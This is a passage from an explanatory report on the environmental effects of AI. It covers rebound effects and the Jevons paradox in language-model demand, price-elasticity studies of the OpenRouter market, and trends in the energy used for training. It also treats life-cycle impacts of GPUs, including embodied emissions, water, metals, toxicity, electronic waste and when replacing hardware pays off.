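Total energy use depends on how much energy each answer takes and how many answers people ask for, and people may ask for more when answers become cheaper. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better engines burned less coal for the same work, but total coal consumption rose because cheaper coal power opened up new uses. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect. When it exceeds the original saving, they call it backfire or the Jevons paradox.

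Rebound is the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels. Halving the energy per query at the translation service described earlier should save 1,000 of its 2,000 kWh a day. If people then send 50% more queries, the service uses 1,500 kWh and loses half the saving, a rebound of 50%. If they send three times as many queries as before, it uses 3,000 kWh, a rebound of 200%.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, describe several forms this could take with AI. In direct rebound, a more efficient product gets cheaper and people use more of it, as with the translation service. In indirect rebound, people spend the savings on something else. For example, the owner of an economical car may put the money saved on petrol towards a flight. Economy-wide rebound comes from changes in what whole industries produce, and it can be especially large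 for general-purpose technologies such as electricity or the internet. Saving time can have similar effects, since someone with a robot vacuum cleaner may spend the free hour shopping.

Economists have begun to study direct rebound for language models, because they can observe how much more people buy when prices fall.

### The condition for backfire

The price elasticity of demand, written η here, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At η = 0.8, a 1% price cut raises use by about 0.8%. Studies usually report the elasticity with a minus sign, because use rises as price falls.

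Suppose developers divide the energy per query by g, the price falls in the same proportion, and η is the same at every price. Use then grows by a factor of g^η while each query takes 1/g of the energy:

new total energy ÷ old total energy = g^η ÷ g = g^(η − 1)

Total energy falls if η is below 1 and rises if η is above 1, which is called backfire. If η equals 1, the extra use cancels the saving.

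Masley, in *Jevons’ Paradox*, a blog post, quotes a news report that Google cut the electricity for a Gemini text prompt by a factor of 33 in a year. With g = 33, the formula gives:

| η | Growth in use | Total energy compared with before | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 times | 0.17 times | 15% |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 0.50 times | 48% |
| 1.0 | 33 times | 1.00 times | 100% |
| 1.1 | 47 times | 1.42 times | 143% |

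A small difference in elasticity determines whether the service uses half as much energy as before or 1.4 times as much. Usage grows enormously in both cases, so rapid growth alone is not a sign of backfire.

### What the formula assumes

Price often does not fall as fast as energy use. A reader of Masley's post pointed out that power is only about 10% of the cost of computing on GPUs. At that share, cutting the electricity for each query by a factor of 33 and changing nothing else would lower the cost by less than 10%. Even at η = 1.1, use would rise by only 12% and total energy would fall by about 97%.

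Backfire, where increased use outweighs the savings from efficiency, is very unlikely for improvements that save only electricity, such as better cooling. Compressing a model or using larger batches also reduces the GPU time needed per query. This saves on hardware as well as electricity, so the price can fall much further. Backfire is therefore more likely with these methods, which NLP researchers have called green, than with better cooling.

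Companies also decide how much of a saving to pass on to customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* announced that efficiency gains had allowed the company to cut prices by 80% for Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, and by 20% for the mid-range Terra. Customers of Sol, the most powerful version, got faster answers at the same price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheaper Chinese models had increased the pressure on OpenAI to justify its prices, so the 80% price cut is poor evidence of an 80% energy saving.

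The formula also treats every query as the same kind of work. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. If the energy per token had halved over those months, the average request would still have used 1.4 times as much energy. The price of a model of a given quality fell over the same period, but the study could not establish whether lower prices caused the longer requests. Its estimates of the effect of price on request length ranged from −0.12 to +0.19.

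Use can grow for reasons unrelated to efficiency, such as better models or an employer's decision to adopt AI. Only the growth that efficiency causes is rebound. To measure rebound, researchers need to know how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gain.

### The argument that AI will backfire

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argue that making a model more efficient does not necessarily reduce total consumption, and that an increase is "highly plausible". Companies compete for growth, so they have reason to use the savings for larger models and new products. They were responding partly to a 2022 forecast by Google and Berkeley researchers that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink. Those researchers also corrected the largest estimate in a 2019 study led by Strubell.

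The evidence offered for backfire is that efficiency and consumption have risen together. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although its chips were becoming more efficient. Data centres' average PUE has fallen while their total energy use has grown. Both facts are consistent with backfire, but they would also be expected if demand had grown for other reasons and efficiency had limited the rise in consumption.

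Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that the Jevons paradox holds only under certain conditions, and they cite the energy economist Steve Sorrell's criticism that it oversimplifies how efficiency, growth and behaviour affect each other. They also note that alarming forecasts made during the dot-com boom about computing's energy use did not come true. Their argument is strongest against the assumption that efficiency will lower total energy use.

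In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a reason AI might differ from earlier computing. Demand for search or video eventually slows because people have only so many questions to look up and hours to watch. Language models were also limited, because developers could train them only on text people had written. Reasoning models can produce and check their own training material, and they often answer better when they work for longer. Wiesner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have no natural saturation point. They expect that developers would use even a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency for deeper reasoning and wider use.

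They also think efficiency gains will become harder to find. The largest data centres already have a PUE of about 1.1, so eliminating all remaining overhead would save only 9% of their energy. They therefore want limits on energy use, such as caps or taxes.

Demand can be limited even without a technical limit, because someone has to pay for the extra computation. Wiesner and colleagues describe improvement as needing exponential investment, which means that each further gain costs much more than the last. Reasoning can take several times the energy for a small gain in score, as Yang and Armour's tests showed, so many customers will decide that a quick answer is good enough. Wiesner and colleagues explain how backfire could happen, but they provide no data on customers' choices to show that demand is elastic enough to cause it.

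### Data centres from 2010 to 2018

The best-known evidence against backfire comes from before the AI boom. Between 2010 and 2018, computation in the world's data centres grew by 550%, but their electricity use grew by only about 6%, to roughly 205 terawatt-hours. Forecasters in 2010 had expected a 70% increase, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. A major reason for the difference was that companies moved work from their own server rooms to cloud data centres, which keep their machines busier and so need fewer of them.

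These figures show that electricity use need not rise much when computing expands rapidly. They say surprisingly little about rebound. Computation grew to 6.5 times its earlier level and electricity use to 1.06 times, so the energy per unit of computation fell by a factor of about 6.1. If cheaper computing had caused all the growth in use, the elasticity would have been:

η = ln 6.5 ÷ ln 6.1 ≈ 1.03

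The totals are consistent with both slight backfire and zero rebound. There was slight backfire if the efficiency gains caused all the growth in use. Rebound was zero if people would have bought smartphones and watched online video just as much without the gains. In that case, data centres without those gains would have used 6.5 times as much electricity as in 2010.

Luccioni and colleagues accept that efficiency was largely enough to control computing's impact in the past, but doubt that it still is. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) supports their doubt. It reports that data-centre workloads grew by 340% while energy use grew by 20–70%, so efficiency still offset most of the growth, but a smaller share than between 2010 and 2018.

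### Do people buy more when the price falls?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates price elasticities of demand from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices. Because the model is identical, when a host cuts its price and then sells more, the price cut is probably the reason.

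They analysed 32,539 daily records. A simple comparison of prices and sales gave an elasticity of −0.55, which is unreliable because the best models tend to be expensive and popular. Comparing hosts of the same model gave −1.08. When they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity, they got −1.11.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that backfire does not occur in the short run, although their estimated elasticity of 1.11 seems to imply it, because the estimate includes customers who switch hosts. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day and one cuts its price by 10%. At an elasticity of 1.11, it sells about 11 million more. If all 11 million come from the other host's customers, total sales are still 200 million and the market's elasticity is zero. Some of the new sales may come from people who would otherwise have bought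 nothing, but the market's elasticity will still be lower than a single host's.

New models can either replace old ones or add to total use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model released the same month, drew few customers away from other models, and total use on OpenRouter grew. This suggests that cheap models bring in new use, although Demirer and colleagues had no comparable group of customers without access to the new model.

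Demirer and colleagues' estimates have two other weaknesses. When customers don't name a host, OpenRouter's software chooses one partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software and not from buyers. The estimates also capture only quick reactions, and a company may take a year to build a product around a cheaper model. The researchers say that backfire remains possible over longer periods.

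A 2026 student thesis at New York University gives less certain results. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, used weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models hardly changed in that time, so he grouped 53 models into 20 products by company and tier, such as a company's cheapest models. He also had to assume how large the whole market was, including sales outside OpenRouter:

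| Assumed market, compared with sales on OpenRouter | Average elasticity |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | −1.10 |
| 2 times (preferred) | −0.78 |
| 2.5 times | −1.21 |

The calculation failed when the assumed market size was three times OpenRouter's sales. The elasticity estimates fall on both sides of −1, so whether demand appears elastic depends on the assumed market size. These estimates, too, include customers who switch products. Lisk warns against relying on the exact elasticity and puts more weight on the finding that customers switch much more readily among open models, or among closed ones, than between the two groups.

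*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through OpenRouter, describes total demand as inelastic but reports "some evidence" that people used very cheap, fast models for so many more tasks that they consumed more tokens overall. The studies draw on overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they covered different markets. None covers people who use a chatbot for free or for a fixed monthly fee. These users pay nothing extra for another question, so a lower price per token affects them only if the company raises its limits or adds features.

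### The discounts of summer 2026

OpenAI's price cuts came closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, customers could buy Terra and Luna through OpenRouter at half price, and on 30 July OpenAI also cut its standard prices. Together, these cuts made Terra 60% cheaper and Luna 90% cheaper. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, which had no discount at the time, rose by only 11%.

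Calculated from the full discounts, these increases imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. But much of the new use shifted from other models. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter grew by 7.1 percentage points, while models from other companies lost 5.3 points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. OpenRouter concludes that about three quarters of the gain came from OpenAI's competitors.

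Shares always add up to 100%, so they can't show whether total use grew, but the post's other figures allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, or 1.75 times, while its token sales "nearly doubled". Total tokens on OpenRouter must therefore have grown by less than 15%, since 2 ÷ 1.75 is 1.14. The usual growth in use could explain most or all of that increase. In Lisk's data, weekly use tripled in half a year, or about 4% a week, and the middle of the discount period came almost three weeks after the middle of the comparison period. Two very large price cuts may therefore have added little or nothing to total use at first.

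Even the growth on OpenRouter may overstate the growth in AI use. The half-price offer applied only there, so some developers may have switched to it for work they had previously run directly through OpenAI. The three models had also launched 18 days before the offer began, and new models often gain users for a while.

About 32% of the customers who used Terra or Luna during the offer continued after it ended, when daily use of the two models was 38% higher than during the offer. Prices were still below their original level because OpenAI's own cuts remained in force. OpenRouter had only six days of data from after the offer, too few to show whether developers would build new products around the cheaper models.

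### Why spending is a poor guide to energy

Demirer and colleagues define backfire as a rise in total spending when costs fall. This definition works in a simple market where energy is the only cost and competition keeps the price equal to it. The price of a language model must also cover chips, staff and perhaps profit, so spending and energy use can move in opposite directions.

At the same level of measured ability, open models on OpenRouter cost about 90% less than closed ones, but they are unlikely to use 90% less electricity. A customer who switches to an open model of similar ability might spend a tenth as much and use about the same amount of energy.

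When the summer discounts cut Luna's price by 90%, customers used 13.8 times as many tokens but spent only about 1.4 times as much. If the energy per token stayed the same, Luna's energy use also rose 13.8-fold. Total energy use may still have fallen, because many customers were switching from other models, some of which probably used more energy per token than Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's three. Nobody can tell whether it fell without energy figures for each model.

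An elasticity based on price per token also does not count a switch to more capable models as a response to lower prices. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly stable because they moved to more capable models. Customers used much of the saving to get better answers, which is closer to what Wiesner and colleagues fear than a simple rise in the number of cheap queries.

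### Has the footprint of training levelled off?

Patterson and colleagues' 2022 forecast was narrower than the paper's title suggests. They predicted that the carbon footprint of training would "at first plateau and then shrink" before 2030 if everyone in machine learning adopted four practices: efficient models, specialised chips, cloud data centres and locations with clean electricity. They had calculated that these practices together could cut the energy for training a Transformer-quality model 83-fold and its emissions 747-fold over four years. The forecast covered emissions from electricity but not from making hardware.

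In one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, machine learning accounted for between 10% and 15% of Google's energy use, even though the company was using machine learning more. But Google's total energy use was also growing, so efficiency had slowed the increase in machine learning's energy use without stopping it.

In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) tested whether such improvements had reduced the impact of training. They used a database of notable AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI, which had enough information to assess 234 of its 897 entries. For 131 models, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time. For the other 103, they divided the FLOPs by 27% of the chip's maximum speed, because chips rarely work at full speed during training. They then estimated electricity use, carbon emissions and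 the use of scarce metals.

All three rose exponentially between 2012 and 2025, even though chips became more efficient. Morand and colleagues also calculated that the impacts would have kept growing even if the carbon intensity of the electricity had fallen by up to 25% every year from 2019.

The study is good evidence that training a leading model takes much more energy than it used to. It is weaker evidence about total energy use, because it covers only some notable models and leaves out most failed experiments. It also can't establish that efficiency caused the growth. Morand and colleagues suggest a "producer rebound", in which developers used efficient chips to train larger models, but competition might have led to larger models anyway.

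Total data centre electricity use shows little sign of levelling off. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in April 2026, puts it at 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use in data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50%. The 2025 total is more than twice the estimate for 2018, although the two estimates may not count exactly the same things. The IEA expects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand.

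The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7%. But they contributed around half of the increase in US electricity use that year, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

These totals combine training with inference and with computing unrelated to AI, so they do not test the forecast directly. A defender of the forecast could also say that developers did not all adopt the four practices, and that the decade is not over. Even if training levels off, other work may not. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) argues that fewer training runs can coincide with more fine-tuning, more generated training data and far more inference. The Olmo 3 figures show that final training runs may account for only a small share of development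 energy.

This growth happened even though the IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year. If AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity and each task needed a tenth as much energy, they could have done 15 times as much of the same work. According to major AI companies, the number of active users only tripled. Much of the remaining capacity probably went to heavier tasks, since reasoning, agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as a simple text answer. By comparison, using simple AI answers for all the world's conventional internet searches would take less than 4 TWh a year.

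Shortages of chips and grid connections may also make rebound larger for a time. If a company has more customers than its data centres can serve, a model that needs half the computation lets it serve twice as many with the same machines. Electricity use then stays about the same, a rebound of 100%, and grows only as quickly as the company can open new data centres. However, the company may later need to build less than it would have without the more efficient model.

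### What people gain from using more

Extra use can be worthwhile. Someone who translates three times as many documents because translation has become cheaper presumably finds the translations useful. Experiments by students who could not previously afford them also count as rebound, so a method can let more people do research, as Schwartz and colleagues wanted, without reducing emissions.

Masley makes the stronger claim that more use can be good for the climate. As solar panels became cheaper to make, factories made far more of them and used more energy in total, but the panels prevented much more carbon dioxide than their manufacture caused. He argues that AI may do the same, for example by helping to run electricity grids, heat buildings or plan journeys. He thinks AI will probably prevent more emissions than it causes, but says this is very uncertain.

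The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035 if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them. That is about 3,600 TWh, almost four times what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. But the IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. The potential saving is about 3% of final energy consumption, so the extra demand could cancel most or all of it.

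AI can also increase emissions outside the data centre. Luccioni and colleagues describe how AI is used to find and extract oil and gas, and Masley himself expects self-driving cars to make travel so cheap that people travel more.

The comparison with solar panels fits some uses of AI better than others. A solar panel replaces electricity that a gas or coal plant might have produced, so making more panels usually helps. A chatbot that writes more advertisements has no similar effect. The reader who commented on the cost of power also objected that generative AI causes most of the growth in power use, while the promising energy savings come from other kinds of deep learning. The savings from a better system for heating buildings may well justify the electricity it uses, but they are no reason to call a compressed chatbot green.

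## Harms that energy and carbon figures leave out

Energy use is only part of AI's effect on the environment, because the chips also have to be made, cooled and eventually disposed of. Wright and colleagues' third objection to relying on efficiency is that it ignores these effects and may make them worse. For example, the rebound effect may increase demand for hardware, and denser server racks may need more water for cooling. They acknowledge that nobody knew at the time how much of the damage from mining and electronic waste came from machine learning. Researchers have since filled some of the gaps.

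### Life-cycle assessment

Life-cycle assessment is an internationally standardised method for adding up the impacts of a product or service. It has four main steps:

- **Functional unit:** choose what to assess, such as driving a car one kilometre or training one model.
- **System boundary:** decide which equipment and stages to count. A "cradle-to-gate" assessment stops when the product leaves the factory, while a "cradle-to-grave" one adds transport, use and disposal.
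- **Inventory:** list the materials and energy that go in and the pollution and waste that come out.
- **Impact categories:** convert the list into effects such as climate change, water use or toxicity. The European Commission uses 16 categories, according to *The environmental impact of ICT*.

Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, applied all 16 categories to Nvidia's A100, a GPU widely used for training from 2020 to 2023. They took broken cards apart, used hot sulphuric acid to expose some of the chips inside, and ground up the components to identify their metals. They used commercial databases for information that a teardown cannot reveal, such as the energy a factory uses to make each square centimetre of chip. When they tried a different database for the main chip and its memory, the estimated manufacturing emissions changed by around 50%.

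The assessment covered only the graphics card and the electricity it used. It left out the rest of the server, the cooling system and the building, so its results understate the full impact of training a model.

### Emissions from making the hardware

Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of hardware. Because a GPU works on many jobs during its life, assessors usually give each job a share in proportion to the time it takes:

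embodied emissions of a job = hardware footprint × hours used ÷ lifetime hours

Falk and colleagues estimated the footprint of an A100 GPU at 141 kg of CO2e, excluding the electricity it uses. They assumed that it runs constantly for three years, or 26,280 hours, which gives 0.0054 kg per hour. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, took 1.08 million GPU-hours, so its share of the GPUs' footprint was 5.8 tonnes. An earlier study used a slightly higher footprint per GPU but estimated only 3.6 tonnes for the same training run, mainly because it assumed that the GPUs would last six years.

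That earlier study, from 2023, is the source of an often-quoted figure that embodied emissions made up 22% of BLOOM's total (11.2 of 50.5 tonnes). It counted servers as well as GPUs and based the server figures on a comparable machine. The share was also high because BLOOM trained on France's low-carbon electricity. Falk and colleagues' figures for the GPUs alone show how much the grid matters:

| Carbon intensity of electricity | Emissions from electricity | Embodied emissions | Embodied share |
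|---|---|---|---|
| 90 g/kWh (their figure for France) | 38.9 tonnes | 5.8 tonnes | 13% |
| 450 g/kWh (for comparison) | 194 tonnes | 5.8 tonnes | 3% |

The French company Mistral AI published a broader assessment of its Large 2 model, prepared with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. Training the model and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water, according to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) attributes 11% of the emissions to hardware. Two other consultancies reviewed the work, but Mistral did not publish the model's energy use, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The company also acknowledged that it had to approximate the impact of making GPUs.

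Manufacturing newer chips emits more carbon. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates that the manufacturing footprint of Nvidia's workstation cards rose from around 50 kg of CO2e in 2013 to around 200 kg for recent models, and that memory was the fastest-growing part. It puts the H100 at 225 kg, while Nvidia's assessment implies 164 kg. Most of the disagreement is over memory, which accounts for 176 kg in the paper's estimate and 68 kg in Nvidia's. ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* gives a lower range of 60 to 150 kg for eight cards.

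A relative reduction in emissions can hide a rise in embodied emissions, as it did with Google's TPUs. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* that emissions per unit of computation fell threefold between two generations of the chips. Schön and colleagues point out that embodied emissions per chip rose 1.8-fold between the same generations.

### Water

Withdrawal is the water a facility takes from a river, aquifer or public supply. Consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates. *The environmental impact of ICT* cites an IEA estimate that data centres withdrew around 5,500 billion litres in 2023 and consumed around 560 billion. Consumption could reach 1,200 billion litres by 2030.

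AI consumes water in three places. Many data centres evaporate it to remove heat, power stations evaporate it while generating electricity, and chip factories use very pure water for rinsing. Estimates often differ because they count different places. Wright and colleagues give 700,000 litres for training GPT-3, which covers only cooling at the data centre. The study that produced this estimate puts the total at 5.4 million litres when electricity generation is included. Google reports 0.26 millilitres for a typical Gemini text prompt, but counts only on-site cooling. Mistral AI reports 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer and also counts indirect use. The difference of more than 170 times is therefore weak evidence of which company's model is more efficient.

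Water use is least certain for chip factories. Schön and colleagues cite two estimates of the water these factories withdraw worldwide each year for all kinds of chips, one below 200 billion litres and the other 450 billion. The lower estimate extrapolates from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the higher one from European Union factories, which may recycle less water.

Researchers disagree on whether making hardware uses more water than running it. Mistral attributed about 5% of its water footprint to hardware, and Falk and colleagues attributed 86% of GPT-4's to the electricity used in training. But *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that making a small server used over 1,700 times as much water as generating the electricity to run it for six years in Germany. Its method counts water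 in dry regions more heavily, which raises the figure for chips from drought-prone places such as Taiwan. Falk and colleagues' method also allows for local scarcity, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Until someone reconciles these results, the water used in manufacturing is a poor basis for choosing between two systems.

### Minerals and chemicals

An ordinary server weighs about 16 kg and contains roughly 1.4 kg of aluminium, 1 kg of copper, 60 grams of tin and 1.2 grams of gold, according to Schön and colleagues. AI servers probably need more metal, especially copper for power and cooling, but manufacturers do not publish full lists of materials.

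The amount of a metal used is a poor guide to the harm caused by producing it. Small-scale gold mining releases over 1,000 tonnes of mercury a year, and tin mining in Indonesia has damaged coral reefs. Refining bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, leaves caustic "red mud", which burst from a storage pond at Ajka in Hungary in 2010. AI accounts for only a small part of the demand for these metals, and nobody has established its share.

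Assessors usually measure metal use as depletion, in kilograms of antimony, a scarce metal. According to Mistral AI, a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kg of antimony and a kilogram of copper as 0.000000161 kg. The copper figure is hard to reconcile with the teardown of the A100. Falk and colleagues put the card's metal depletion at about 6 grams of antimony and attributed 80% of it to the heat sink, which is 98% copper. At Mistral's rate, the card's entire weight in copper, 1.5 kg, would count for less than a thousandth of a gram. Depletion figures from different assessments may therefore not be comparable. They also measure how fast people are using up scarce metals, not pollution, so metal from a clean mine would have the same figure as metal from one that poisons a river.

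Toxicity is measured separately from climate impact. Falk and colleagues estimate that making the GPUs caused 94.5% of the cancer-related toxicity of training GPT-4 but less than 3% of its climate impact, so an efficiency gain that saves only electricity would barely change that toxicity. Toxicity is expressed as an estimated number of cases of disease, which does not show who falls ill or where. The researchers warn that the same number could mean severe harm to a few people or slight harm to many.

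Chip factories use around 500 chemicals. Some are fluorinated gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and can make up 80–90% of a factory's direct greenhouse gas emissions. A good carbon account includes these gases but not PFAS, or "forever chemicals", which barely break down in the environment. PFAS that the process does not use up mostly end up in the factory's wastewater. Google's assessment of its TPUs covers neither chemical waste nor water. Morand and colleagues also left out toxicity and water because they could not find good, recent open data.

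### Electronic waste

Generative AI could produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030, according to research that Schön and colleagues cite. Averaged over ten years, even the high estimate is less than 1% of the about 62 million tonnes the world produces each year.

The harm from electronic waste depends more on how it is handled than on how much it weighs. In 2022, only 22.3% of the world's electronic waste was formally collected and recycled. Outside formal recycling, people recover metals by burning equipment in the open or dissolving it in acid, which releases toxic chemicals and damages their health. Servers from large data centres are probably handled better. One European waste company reported that it reused or recycled 81% of the mass of the servers it collected. But most of that mass is steel and other bulk metal, and recovering the scarce metals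 is often unprofitable. Some operators also shred working equipment to protect the data on it.

Life-cycle assessments measure the harm from disposal poorly. Falk and colleagues estimated that disposal accounts for 35% of the A100 GPU's toxicity to freshwater life, even though their databases covered only legal treatment. Illegal dumping would add to that, but they had no data to estimate how much.

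### Air pollution and noise

Coal and gas power stations emit fine particles and gases that damage the lungs and heart. Data centres can also pollute the air directly when they test diesel backup generators or run gas turbines on site. The IEA expects gas and coal to supply about half of data centres' electricity in the near term, according to *The environmental impact of ICT*.

To compare particles with other impacts, Falk and colleagues divided each impact by the amount that one person could cause in a year if everyone stayed within the planet's ecological limits. On that scale, training GPT-4 in Iowa used the yearly climate allowance of 11,522 people and the particle allowance of 2,884, though these figures depend on a leaked estimate of its training time. For BLOOM in France, the figures were 53 people for climate and nearly 100 for particles. Particles can therefore be a larger impact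 than climate change, especially where electricity is low in carbon.

These results describe the average effects of supplying electricity, so they do not show how much pollution people breathe in a particular town. That depends on the wind, chimney height and the number of people nearby. Noise is even harder to include because it harms only people within earshot and none of the 16 European categories covers it. Residents would learn more from air monitors and sound meters than from a life-cycle assessment. *Plateau That Never Comes* notes that burdens on local communities are often missing from data-centre reporting or measured inconsistently.

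### When one impact falls and another rises

Evaporative cooling saves electricity by using water. A litre of water carries away about 0.7 kWh of heat as it evaporates, so removing the heat from 1 kWh of computing takes about 1.5 litres. Suppose the pumps and fans of an evaporative system use 0.1 kWh for each kWh of computing, and a dry system uses 0.3 kWh and no water. If the grid emits 400 grams of CO2e and consumes 1.5 litres of water per kWh, evaporative cooling has these effects:

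electricity saved = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 kWh

emissions avoided = 0.2 × 400 = 80 grams

extra water = 1.5 − (0.2 × 1.5) = 1.2 litres

The evaporative system has a better PUE (1.1 compared with 1.3) and lower emissions, but it is still a bad choice for a town short of water, particularly if the power station is on a river hundreds of kilometres away. Wright and colleagues expect denser racks to consume more water because they need liquid cooling, but that depends on the design. A sealed loop that releases heat through dry radiators consumes very little water.

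Moving computing to a cleaner grid can reduce carbon emissions but increase water use. López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated the impacts of running the same server in different countries. In Sweden, its total emissions over six years were 82% lower than in Poland, but generating its electricity used five times as much water after weighting for scarcity. Evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs may explain the higher water use.

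Making a solid-state drive emits over ten times as much carbon as making a hard disk, but hard disks use more scarce metal and cause more toxic pollution. In López-Rauhut and colleagues' tests, training from a hard disk was 65% less energy-efficient than training from a solid-state drive. Storing the images in a format that the hard disk could read in sequence almost closed the gap without any new hardware.

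### Replacing a GPU

López-Rauhut and colleagues also worked out when a laboratory should replace an old GPU. Their example is a server with an RTX 2080 Ti bought in 2019, which trains an image-recognition model 90% of the time. The laboratory can keep the card until the end of 2026 or replace it in 2021 with an RTX A6000, which does the same work with about a quarter less electricity. These are the changes in emissions over the six years if the laboratory replaces the card, calculated from their totals:

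| | Poland | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (kg CO2e) | −1,447 | −752 | −44 |
| Making the new card (kg CO2e) | +253 | +253 | +253 |
| Net change (kg CO2e) | −1,194 | −499 | +209 |
| Change in total emissions | −18% | −13% | +18% |

Replacing the card cuts emissions in Poland and Germany but raises them in Sweden, where the electricity was already so clean that there were few emissions to cut. In all three countries, the replacement increases metal depletion by 10%. It also increases the water used in manufacturing by 21%, while reducing the water used to generate the server's electricity by 26%.

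The break-even point follows from the same figures. The new card saves about 26% of the emissions from electricity, so making up for its 253 kg requires:

253 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 970 kg of emissions from running the old card

A German laboratory that used the old card only 30% of the time would have emitted 962 kg from electricity over the six years. Replacing the card would have left its total emissions almost unchanged.

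The manufacturing figure of 253 kg may be too high, since ADEME found no more than 150 kg for any of its eight cards. At 150 kg, replacement would save about 100 kg for the lightly used German server, but would still increase emissions in Sweden. The results for Sweden and for heavy use in Germany are therefore fairly secure, while the result for light use in Germany depends on which database is right.

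Replacing the A6000 with a newer card in 2024 would have cut emissions from the heavily used German server's electricity by another 118 kg but added 227 kg from manufacturing. Buying a new server with each card would have raised total emissions by 51% compared with keeping the old card. All these figures assume a fixed amount of work. If the laboratory had kept its new hardware busy 90% of the time, the extra work would have added 4.7 tonnes of emissions in Germany, far more than any of the upgrades saved.

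Cheaper measures can cut emissions by as much. Leaving the lightly used German server on while idle would have raised its emissions by 64%, and not updating its software would have raised them by 23%.

### What could reverse a comparison?

Most green claims in NLP papers compare two methods on the same hardware. If one method needs half as many GPU-hours as the other, it usually uses less electricity and is assigned half the embodied emissions, metals and electronic waste. Counting these impacts raises both totals but does not change which method is better.

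The order can change if a method saves energy but takes longer. Limiting a GPU's power can have this effect. Suppose a training run normally takes 100 GPU-hours and 40 kWh, and a power limit changes this to 130 GPU-hours and 36 kWh. At the A100's embodied 0.0054 kg per hour, the totals are:

| Grid | Normal run (kg CO2e) | With power limit (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 g/kWh | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| 20 g/kWh | 1.34 | 1.42 |

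The power limit saves 10% of the electricity on both grids, but it cuts total emissions by 9% on the first and raises them by 6% on the second. The job's share of the GPU's metal use and toxic waste rises on both grids, because the job takes up more of the GPU's life.

Comparisons between different chips, places or cooling systems are less reliable. Counting embodied emissions can reverse the result where electricity is very clean, and counting water use can reverse it where water is scarce. Counting toxicity might reverse other comparisons, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell. Leaving out transport or data centre construction matters much less. Transport made up 0.4% of the manufacturing footprint Nvidia reported for a board of eight H100s, and data centre construction accounted for less than 1% of the emissions in Mistral's assessment and less than 5% in Google's.

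AI's share of several global totals is also modest. Morand and colleagues estimated that making the AI cards Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 emitted around 700,000 tonnes of CO2e, which they conceded may look small beside the whole computing sector. The IEA expects emissions from data centres' electricity to reach about 1% of the world's CO2 emissions by 2030. Data centres withdrew 5,500 billion litres of water in 2023, roughly 0.1% of the fresh water people withdraw worldwide. AI accounts for only part of both data-centre figures. For most countries, saving water or carbon in farming or transport matters far more.

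Data centres may cause serious problems for people who live nearby. Data centres use about 20% of Ireland's electricity, and nearly half of US data-centre capacity is in just five regions. During a drought, a data centre competes with nearby homes and farms for water, even if it uses only a small share of the world's supply.

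## Efficiency claims in company reports

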